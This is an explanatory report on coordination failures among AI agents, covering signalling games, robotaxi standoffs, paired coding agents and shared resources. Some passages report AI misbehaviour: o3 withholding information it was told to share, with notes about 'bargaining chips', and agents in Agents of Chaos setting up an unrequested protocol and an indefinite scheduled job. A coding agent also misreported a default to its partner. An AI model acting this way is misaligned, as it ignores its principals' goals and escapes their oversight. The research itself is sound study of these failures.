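Agents built in this tradition can be very good at a single game. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints about them. The maximum score is 25. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best methods for zero-shot coordination score above 24, experienced people score above 20, and the strongest language-model agents average around 15, even with software that helps them make deductions. But the specialised agents need a lot of practice at the game, while a language model can start from a written description.

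### Language models in nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models could coordinate without special training. Their *text agents* read a description of the game and chose one action at a time. Their *code agents* wrote a program for both roles before play started. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partners would be independently developed and that they should aim for high scores with them.

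Each of the nine games is built around one difficulty. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap places through a passage with one tile too narrow for both. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so the players have time to establish a code, and a harder version scrambles the signals. Tiny Hanabi has one best signalling scheme, while its "fixed" version has two equally good schemes and a safe alternative. In Permuted Levers, both players have to find the same lever over ten rounds. In the Matrix Game, they pick a row and a column of a large table with no obviously right choice.

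The table shows how often two text agents failed when each played with another instance of the same model. The "with principles" columns show the results after the researchers added a short set of coordination principles to the prompt.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
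| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that, without the principles, both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. They argue that the games are so simple that a reliable agent should almost never fail, so even 4% counts as high. But the games with several turns had only 50 runs each, so Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions means two failures, while a rate of 2%, which counts as a pass, means one. The evidence is much stronger for Cat and Dog or the Matrix Game.

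Narrow Tunnel, the game most like driving, is one of the two games that both models passed. GPT-5.2 took about nine turns on average, however, while the best programs written by code agents took five. When code agents' programs from different models were paired, they failed to get through the tunnel 17% of the time, compared with 7% when both halves came from the same program.

The gap was far wider in Cat and Dog. Programs written by five leading models averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs by different models played the two roles. About half of those mixed games ended in a wrong guess or another failure. Even two programs written separately by the same model failed 37% of the time, although this figure comes from only three pairings per model. Two of a company's own agents could therefore lack a shared convention.

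### Where the conventions come from

The models' written reasoning shows how some of these clashes arise. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini reasoned that nothing favored either convention, then used "on" for "cat" on the grounds that an action should go with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on means dog" was the natural choice. Gemini gave up a sure 5 for a chance at 10, and neither model seriously considered how likely the other was to disagree.

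Code agents often relied on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "on" comes before "off", so "on" should mean "cat". But other programs treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which makes "off" mean "cat". Alphabetical order can also change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent reading a German description might reverse the code.

Wording affected text agents even when it had no bearing on the payoffs. Replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models remove the wall more often and two smaller models do so less often. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75% of the time to about 5%, even though the copy should find the same convention natural. The rest of the time, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information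 about the animal.

Names can help agents coordinate when everyone understands them the same way. In the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, code agents from different models scored 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all of them paired the letters and numbers in their usual order. An agent trained by other-play would have ignored the names and taken the safe option, worth 8. In Hint–Guess, where one player shows a card to suggest which of the other player's cards is the target, text agents matched the human success rate of about 75%. Both results show that language models can coordinate with strangers in some games.

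Agents can fail to coordinate when labels and payoffs favor different choices. In another of the games, players score by pulling the same lever. One lever pays slightly more, but a different one has the red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff. Both rules are sensible, but two players who follow different rules score nothing.

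### Larger models and more reasoning

Some of the smaller models handled the lack of an agreement with their partner best, though a more capable model might be expected to do better. Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and OLMo-3-32B-Think, with 32 billion, removed the wall over 95% of the time as Alice, and as Bob they took the safe 0.5 when they saw only a light. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, turned on the light regardless of the animal.

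When told that the partner was an identical copy, the two small models removed the wall only about half the time after seeing a dog. Their good behaviour depended on the wording, much as the larger models' bad behaviour did, so it doesn't show that small models understand the problem better.

Giving a model more time to reason had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led to the conclusion that the players shared a convention. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower at higher effort, but the differences were within the margin of error. Newer models did better at higher effort. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of 100 attempts at low effort and in 74% at high effort, and Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at high effort, far less than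 the older GPT-5.2.

This is evidence against a simple version of Hammond and colleagues' forecast that miscoordination will fade as models improve. It doesn't refute the forecast, which concerns a general tendency and relies heavily on agents being able to communicate. Hayler and colleagues also cite a study of the full game of Hanabi, in which teams of different models scored higher when the models were stronger. Models may get better at long, complex games and still fail in odd ways at very short ones.

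### A shared set of written principles

Hayler and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving every agent the same text about how to coordinate, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under this definition, an agent should reject a plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify one, the agent should check whether another signal would work just as well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. If so, the partner may have made the opposite choice. Like other-play, this is a general method that developers can agree on before they know which tasks their agents will face.

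Giving the agents the principles worked perfectly in the original Cat and Dog game for both text agents in the table. In a later test, four models played Alice and Bob in all sixteen combinations, and every pair scored exactly 5 with the principles. Each combination played only five games, but worked examples of good coordination in other games didn't make the models as reliable. Among code agents from different models, the principles reduced failures in Cat and Dog from 51% to 1%.

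The gains elsewhere were less even. Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok had averaged 95.8 points over ten rounds by establishing a code with its partner, but with the principles it took the safe option of revealing the answer every time and scored 50. Failures rose from 3% to 16% for code agents from different models in the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, where the principles discouraged them from using a convention they already shared.

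In Brittle Bridge, the principles replaced collapses with standoffs, a trade-off that matters for traffic. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% with the principles, but its average score improved from about −150 to −16. Agents lose 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 for each turn, so we can infer that the original failures were collapses and the new ones were long waits. In those waits, each agent held back so that the other could cross.

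The researchers also had a language model search for better principles automatically, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge for practice. The search produced one sentence that favors actions which make sense under several of the ways the partner might plausibly interpret them. This sentence improved Grok's results more than the handwritten version did and gave modest gains when different models played together. Neither version helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi.

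These principles suit situations where agents have a safe alternative to guessing, but many driving conventions offer no such alternative. Keeping right is as arbitrary as "on means cat", but a driver who rejects both sides of the road as arbitrary can't drive at all. In such cases, agents need somebody to choose a convention, because being cautious doesn't give them one.

### When both agents wait

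Two drivers choosing a side of the road need to make the same choice, but when two cars meet at a narrow gap, one has to go while the other waits. Identical agents may find coordinating at the gap particularly hard because they tend to make the same choice.

If each of two cars independently waits with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one waits is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half. If both are cautious and *q* is 0.9, the chance is only 18%. They would then need between five and six rounds on average before one went while the other waited, assuming the rounds are independent. If both always waited, neither would ever get through.

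In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. If two identical agents choose independently among *K* targets, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 1 − 1/*K*. With eight targets, it is at most 87.5% per step. They also point out that randomness makes agents worse at tasks where they need to choose the same target. They call these two problems together the "symmetry trap".

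In one test, two copies of a language model had to collect eight balls in ten steps without exchanging messages, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. With no randomness, the agents never finished. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify who should take which balls. Asking each agent to predict what the other would do helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

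Yuan and colleagues propose having each agent look at the whole scene, work out how to divide the tasks, and take the part that matches its label. Across their tests, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with predictions to 99.6%. But every agent followed the same reasoning procedure, so this is a solution for a team rather than for strangers. They acknowledge that agents with different reasoning styles may divide the work differently, though they expect repeated steps to help agents converge.

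A broader test also suggests that models coordinate more easily when they need to choose the same action than when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games without messages and told each model that its partners were copies of it. They scored each game so that 1 was the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst joint result. Several small models did reasonably well when both players gained by matching, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions. Among models with public weights, size didn't predict success.

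Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better and usually beat the equilibrium in two-player games. Identical agents with identical information shouldn't be able to do this reliably in a game that requires different actions, so something in the payoffs or the presentation probably let the models tell the two positions apart. Cars on real streets also differ in such ways, since one may have more room behind it or have reached the gap first, but it is harder to get both cars to use the same difference.

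Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between two teams of two or three agents, though only with the public-weight models. Most of these models fell below the equilibrium in most team games with three actions. An agent in a group has to anticipate how several others will divide themselves, rather than what a single partner will do. Robotaxis may face the same problem when four arrive at a junction together.

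### Making way for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested language models that follow different traffic conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. GPT-4 generated the question-and-answer pairs for this training, and people reviewed them.

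In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A model that can read images described the scene in words, and each of the two driving models chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A simulation counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. Two copies of the original GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 simulations, or 5%. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40, or 77.5%.

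A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly confirms what the experiment's design made likely. The researchers trained the two models to pull over to opposite sides, so the experiment can't show that companies would produce such a clash by accident. It also didn't include a pair of models trained on the same rules. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the failure came from the clash and how much from the extra training, which might have made the models worse drivers.

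Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when their report appeared in 2025. A real robotaxi would also know which country it was in, and a company would be unlikely to send one to Texas with Indian traffic rules. The result is best read as a demonstration that two agents can each follow a good rule and still block an ambulance. How often this could happen on real roads depends on whether companies' cars behave differently in situations that no law covers.

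### Robotaxis that meet on real streets

In July 2024, Jakob Foerster, an AI researcher and co-author of the study by Hayler and colleagues, posted a video of two Waymos hesitating at a narrow passage. Hayler and colleagues describe each car as trying to let the other go first. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening, but fails when the other car is just as cautious.

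Both cars in that encounter were Waymos, and they failed to interact well because they behaved too similarly, not because they followed different conventions. Waymo could have found this problem by testing its cars with one another. The standoff between two Waymos at the Miami Beach intersection may have had the same cause. The jam in Austin is more likely to have been a clash between different companies' conventions.

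In that jam, the Zoox and the Waymo at first took different roles, with one backing up and the other moving forward, so even this case wasn't a simple tie. Each may have been following a reasonable plan that assumed the other had more room. If the Waymo misread the scene instead, it might have stayed put for a human driver too. Only the companies' logs could show which explanation is right.

A useful general test is to imagine a human driver in place of the other robotaxi. If the first robotaxi would have got past a human driver, the interaction between the two robotaxis caused the problem. If it would have stopped anyway, as the Waymo on the Florida causeway would have, the problem was in the first robotaxi itself.

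A fault shared by every car in a fleet can look like a failure of coordination. Suppose an update makes all of one company's cars stop at traffic lights that have lost power. Dozens of them could block a city during a blackout, but each would have stopped even if it had been alone. The company could solve the problem by correcting its software, without any agreement with its competitors. A standoff between two companies' cars, however, may require both companies to change, or at least to learn how the other's cars behave.

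Videos also don't show how common these standoffs are, because people film robotaxis that get stuck and rarely film those that pass one another without trouble. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of encounters between automated cars and the number that went wrong, broken down by company.

It is also uncertain how far the experiments with language models apply to these cars. The cars see each other move and can adjust several times a second, while Alice gets one chance to signal. Hayler and colleagues point to research that uses language models to write driving programs, and argue that failures in a game like Narrow Tunnel would probably carry over to roads if companies used such programs. Because this warning is conditional, it isn't evidence about the software in today's robotaxis.

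### Crash records and traffic law

Driverless-car companies usually defend their cars' safety by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. That comparison matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but it is a poor measure of how well they coordinate with one another, because two cars that stop nose to nose haven't crashed. Among the encounters between machines discussed so far, only the Waymo's contact with a delivery robot in West Hollywood would count as a collision.

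Crash rates also average over all traffic, most of which is still cars with human drivers. A fleet could be excellent at avoiding people but get stuck whenever it met a rival fleet, and such meetings would have been too rare for the problem to affect the average. As robotaxis become a larger share of traffic, past crash rates will become less informative about their most common encounters.

A low crash rate would suggest that stopping usually prevents injuries when a driverless car is unsure, and that coordination failures mostly cause delays. This would support the sceptic's view that they are a nuisance. The main exception is when somebody else urgently needs the road, because a standoff that delays an ambulance could kill the patient.

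Traffic law already supplies most driving conventions, which is the strongest objection to worrying that agents will follow different ones. It sets which side to drive on, what a red light means and who has priority at most junctions. Companies can program these rules directly and have strong reasons to do so. In practice, agents hardly ever have to choose independently between driving on the left and the right. There is therefore good reason to expect that robotaxis will rarely clash over the basic rules of the road.

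Traffic law doesn't cover every situation. A common rule at junctions without signals is to give way to the car on the right. If four cars arrive at the same time from four directions, each has another on its right, so under this rule all of them have to wait. Parked cars can also narrow a street until two drivers who meet there have to negotiate who backs up. Human drivers deal with these cases by waving, flashing their lights or creeping forward, and they don't always agree on what the signals mean.

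These gaps are narrow enough that companies could fix some with explicit rules, such as using registration numbers to decide which car backs up. They could also test their cars together in simulation, which would reveal clashes without requiring either company to publish its software. A radio link would let the cars announce their intentions, although agents that can communicate have other coordination failures.

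## Agents on one team that can talk and still fail

Talking seems an obvious way to prevent miscoordination. In Cat and Dog, one agent could settle the convention by telling the other "on means cat", and two robotaxis at a narrow gap could agree on which one backs up. Agents with the same goal also have no reason to lie to each other.

Programming is a good test of this idea because researchers can run the program and see whether it works. Programmers on a shared project usually edit separate copies of the code, which a tool such as Git then merges. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a *merge conflict* that somebody has to resolve. Even a merge without conflicts can produce a broken program if the two sets of changes are based on different assumptions.

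### Two coding agents against one

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task involves adding two new features to the same program. In the team condition, two agents running the same model get one feature each. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. In the solo condition, one agent gets both features. A run succeeds only if the final code passes the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in formatting, so these don't count against the team.

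| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Every model did worse as a pair than alone. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually get more done than one person, but they didn't have pairs of people attempt the same tasks. Two human programmers who couldn't see each other's code might struggle too.

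Turning off messages made almost no difference to the success rate. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded 17.6% of the time without messages and 17.1% with them. The agents did use the channel, spending up to a fifth of their steps on it, and messages reduced merge conflicts for most models. Pairs that began with a message about their plans had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But programs that merged without a conflict often still didn't work.

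### Agreeing on where but not on what

In one failed run, two agents worked on Jinja, a library for filling in web-page templates. Jinja has a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option controlling whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code.

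The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly made the function ignore capitalization by default. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy, but reported the opposite default for the first option. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy. One sentence stating the correct default and asking the partner to use it could have prevented the failure.

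Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down in other ways, such as questions that nobody answered. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small and a run can fail for more than one reason.

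Neither agent could see the other's copy, which helps explain the first two causes. If one writes "I added the handler at line 50", its partner has to take this on trust. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may have made models wary of claims they can't check. That wariness is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but it hinders teamwork. The researchers propose that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that their partners have something definite to build on.

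### Taking turns

Perhaps the agents failed because they were working at the same time. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared simultaneous work with taking turns. The two agents serve different programmers, but every pair of requests can be satisfied together. In *complementary* tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together, and they don't if, for example, one supplies a list where the other expects a dictionary. In *contradictory* tasks, both requests change the same code, and the obvious way to meet one prevents the other from being met.

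The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to synchronise by message | 22% | 71% |
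| Two at once, with messaging and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Taking turns recovered most of the loss, and messaging recovered little of it on the contradictory tasks. Taking turns was also cheaper. On those tasks, it used 1.18 times as many price-weighted tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) as one agent with both requests, while messaging used 1.63 times as many. Six other combinations of models and software showed broadly the same pattern.

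The second agent in a sequence can read finished code instead of relying on a description, but it doesn't always use that code well. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents see the record of earlier edits, the share of handovers in which one agent overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a partner's edits for failed attempts at their own request. Without the record, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

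When a single agent failed, the cause was a faulty implementation 92% of the time. Most failures with two simultaneous agents had other causes. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two halves passed both sets of tests. Some pairs agreed on a good design, but each agent left the merging to the other.

These success rates don't measure how often agents clash in ordinary work, because the researchers chose only pairs of requests that affect each other. They kept a contradictory task only if simple ways of combining the separate solutions failed, and a complementary task only if neither solution passed the joint test alone. Taking turns is also hard to extend to large projects, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

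Better organisation may help agents that work in parallel. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents, compares three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. One agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using the new system solved 28. The organised pair's lead over one agent is too small to show that it was better, but its gain over the ordinary pair is large. The low scores from January are therefore not a fixed limit on what pairs of agents can do.

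### Help that costs nothing

In programming tasks, it is hard to tell whether an agent couldn't help its partner or just didn't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a simpler setting to separate the two. Ten copies of a model interact for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who has what. Requests and replies are free, and an agent that sends a piece of information also keeps it. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

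The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A task takes two rounds, one to gather the pieces and one to submit, so 20 rounds allow ten cycles. Ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 200 tasks in that time. A program following this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread through the group over time. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 tasks on average, or 17% of the program's average. The less capable o3-mini completed 103, or 50%.

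A group can do badly because its agents don't ask for the right things, don't send what others need, or don't submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out which. With automatic requests, software requests every missing piece and the agents decide whether to send it, so a low score suggests withholding or delay. With automatic replies, every request gets a truthful answer, so a low score suggests poor requests or missed submissions. The scores below are percentages of the optimum.

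| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When replies were guaranteed, o3 reached almost 95%, so it could request information and submit tasks. It stayed at about 15% when the requests were automatic, which suggests that it wasn't sending what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, sent information readily but was bad at collecting it.

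The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Automating the requests should only have made its job easier, but its score fell from 50% to 17%. In the normal game, it responded to about 95% of requests. The volume of automatic requests may have changed how the model behaved. If so, the method doesn't isolate unwillingness as cleanly as it appears to.

Other evidence supports the diagnosis for o3. The researchers had the agents write private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. But when the researchers gave agents a bonus for each piece they sent, worth a tenth of a completed task, o3's output nearly tripled. Telling agents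 the best policy explicitly raised its output by 83%.

These agents were given a common goal, but o3 behaved as if it were in a mixed-motive game. Giving agents the same instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that they will pursue the same goal. Across the eight models tested, capability and performance were almost uncorrelated, so the study doesn't show that more capable models generally cooperate less. Eight models are also too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction.

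Results are similarly uneven in experiments on agents that share a memory. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its simulated worlds and the far smaller GPT-5 nano in 45 of 49, while a top-tier Google model never did.

### Larger teams

Adding agents lets a team do more work but also gives it more decisions to coordinate. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160, although not every pair needs to agree on anything. In a small test on 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, shows a smaller average decline, from 48.8% to 43.1%. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, declined less than the weaker ones.

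Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger test. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and each had its own virtual machine. When an agent finished a change, it opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the main version.

The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged only a small fraction of their pull requests, and that fraction fell steeply as the swarms grew. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, many of which conflicted and were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because their agents stayed out of one another's files. Their typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with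 substantial work on shared files.

Human teams also divide work to avoid getting in each other's way, so keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure. It becomes a problem when a feature requires changes in several places at once. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality, since all the swarms produced bad games with confusing, hard-to-learn interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

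### Copies that make the same choices

Human teams contain people with different habits, but a swarm may consist of copies of one model. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs chose the same title for their first story. When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

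This is the symmetry trap from the ball-collecting experiment on a larger scale. Messages can break the symmetry, but only if agents send them before committing to a choice and don't all propose the same way to divide the work.

Similar agents are also less useful for checking one another's work. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a bug. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only once in 3,125 cases. If they are exact copies that always make the same mistakes, all five miss it one time in five. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different makers, but still less than people do.

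### Facts scattered across a group

A group can also go wrong when each member knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three good points about Ann, and each knows a different good point about Ben. If every point counts equally, each agent sees Ann ahead by three to one. If they pooled what they know, they would see Ben ahead by four to three. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

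Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts and acting on them as a group.

With two options, a group that tossed a coin would be right half the time. The weaker models did worse than that because the facts everybody shared pointed to the wrong answer. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem, although its groups still made mistakes that a single informed agent would have avoided.

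In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran repeated group discussions in which majorities could override agents with relevant expertise, even when the moderator initially disagreed with the majority. Telling agents to trust lone dissenters more isn't a safe remedy, because a dissenter may be wrong or lying. When Anthropic tested agents that relied on four informants, one of whom sometimes lied, the agents were too trusting. Agents need to judge when a claim deserves belief, because making them generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one failure but worsen the other.

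### Agents left running together

The studies so far end when a task is finished or time runs out. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running for two weeks with email, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Some agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and the rest used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

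In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

The cost was small, and the agents were following an instruction that had no stopping point. It is more worrying that neither agent ended the exchange or asked whether it should continue. In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but didn't step in, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes.

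An accidental episode inspired these tests. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages, so behaviour that looks autonomous can depend on human input. Shapira and colleagues also say that people initiated most of the agents' actions during the study. They were looking for examples of what can go wrong, so their cases don't show how often it does.

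### Why interdependence matters

Groups of agents can also be productive. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code found 21.

This isn't a fair measure of the value of teamwork, because the swarm used about 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm could also search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't allowed to search. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found many that the other missed. The swarm's agents also built their own tools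 and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

Anthropic attributes the contrast with the game experiment to how much the agents depended on one another. An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't invalidate the flaws that others find. But if one agent changes how a game stores a player's position, every part of the game that uses the position may break. Tasks like building a game have high *interdependence*, meaning that the success of one agent's work depends on the choices of others.

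Suppose two agents that need to agree on a detail do so 95% of the time. If a project has 20 such details and each has to be right, all of them will be right only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and teams can find and repair some of them, but even a high rate of agreement may not be enough for a tightly connected project.

Depending on other agents is most dangerous when an agent can't inspect what it depends on. This helps explain why taking turns worked better than messaging in the programming tests, although the second agent still had to treat the first one's code as worth keeping. Clear roles also matter. Huang and colleagues found that agents did worst when their assignments were moderately vague. Agents followed precise assignments and divided the work themselves when assignments were very vague, but partial instructions interfered with their attempts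 to adapt.

No experiment here varied interdependence while holding the models, the tools and the difficulty of the work constant. The security and game projects differ in many ways, and language models may be better at finding flaws than at designing an enjoyable game. Still, the explanation fits the programming results, and designers can act on it by dividing work into parts with few dependencies between them, agreeing on how the parts will connect before work starts, and testing the combined result early.

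Agents can divide the work this way only if their instructions are compatible. When Anthropic told three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, no division of the work could have satisfied all three instructions.

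## Shared resources and conflicting instructions

Agents can clash even when each does exactly what its principal asked. Their instructions may contradict each other, or together require more of a shared resource than there is. For example, if five boats fish one lake, each owner gains by asking the crew for a slightly bigger catch, but all five lose if the fish die out.

Economists call a shared lake a *common-pool resource*. Many users draw on it, it renews itself, and nobody can easily keep others out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts how Garrett Hardin made the ruin of such resources famous in 1968, and how Elinor Ostrom later showed that it isn't inevitable. Communities can sustain a shared resource by monitoring its use and punishing overuse, with penalties that start small and grow. AI agents that share a computing budget or a calendar have no such arrangements unless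 somebody supplies them or the agents work out their own.

### Apples and wolves

In the first experiments on this question with learned agents, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of small neural networks by reinforcement learning in two games on a grid. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

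The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit. The agents learned fairly peaceful policies when apples were plentiful or when a hit removed the rival only briefly. They fired much more often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for longer. The agents received no reward for aggression itself, but learned it because it helped them collect apples when there weren't enough for both.

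In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, any wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. Raising the bonus for a joint catch, or widening the distance, made the wolves hunt together more. Some pairs met first and hunted side by side, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before attacking.

Neither game has an action called "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues treated cooperation as a property of a whole policy. For Gathering, they took policies learned under peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies learned under harsh conditions as defectors, and let them play one another. Let *R* be the average score of a cooperator that meets a cooperator, and *P* that of a defector that meets a defector. When the two kinds meet, the defector scores *T* and the cooperator scores *S*. The game is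 a *sequential social dilemma* if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

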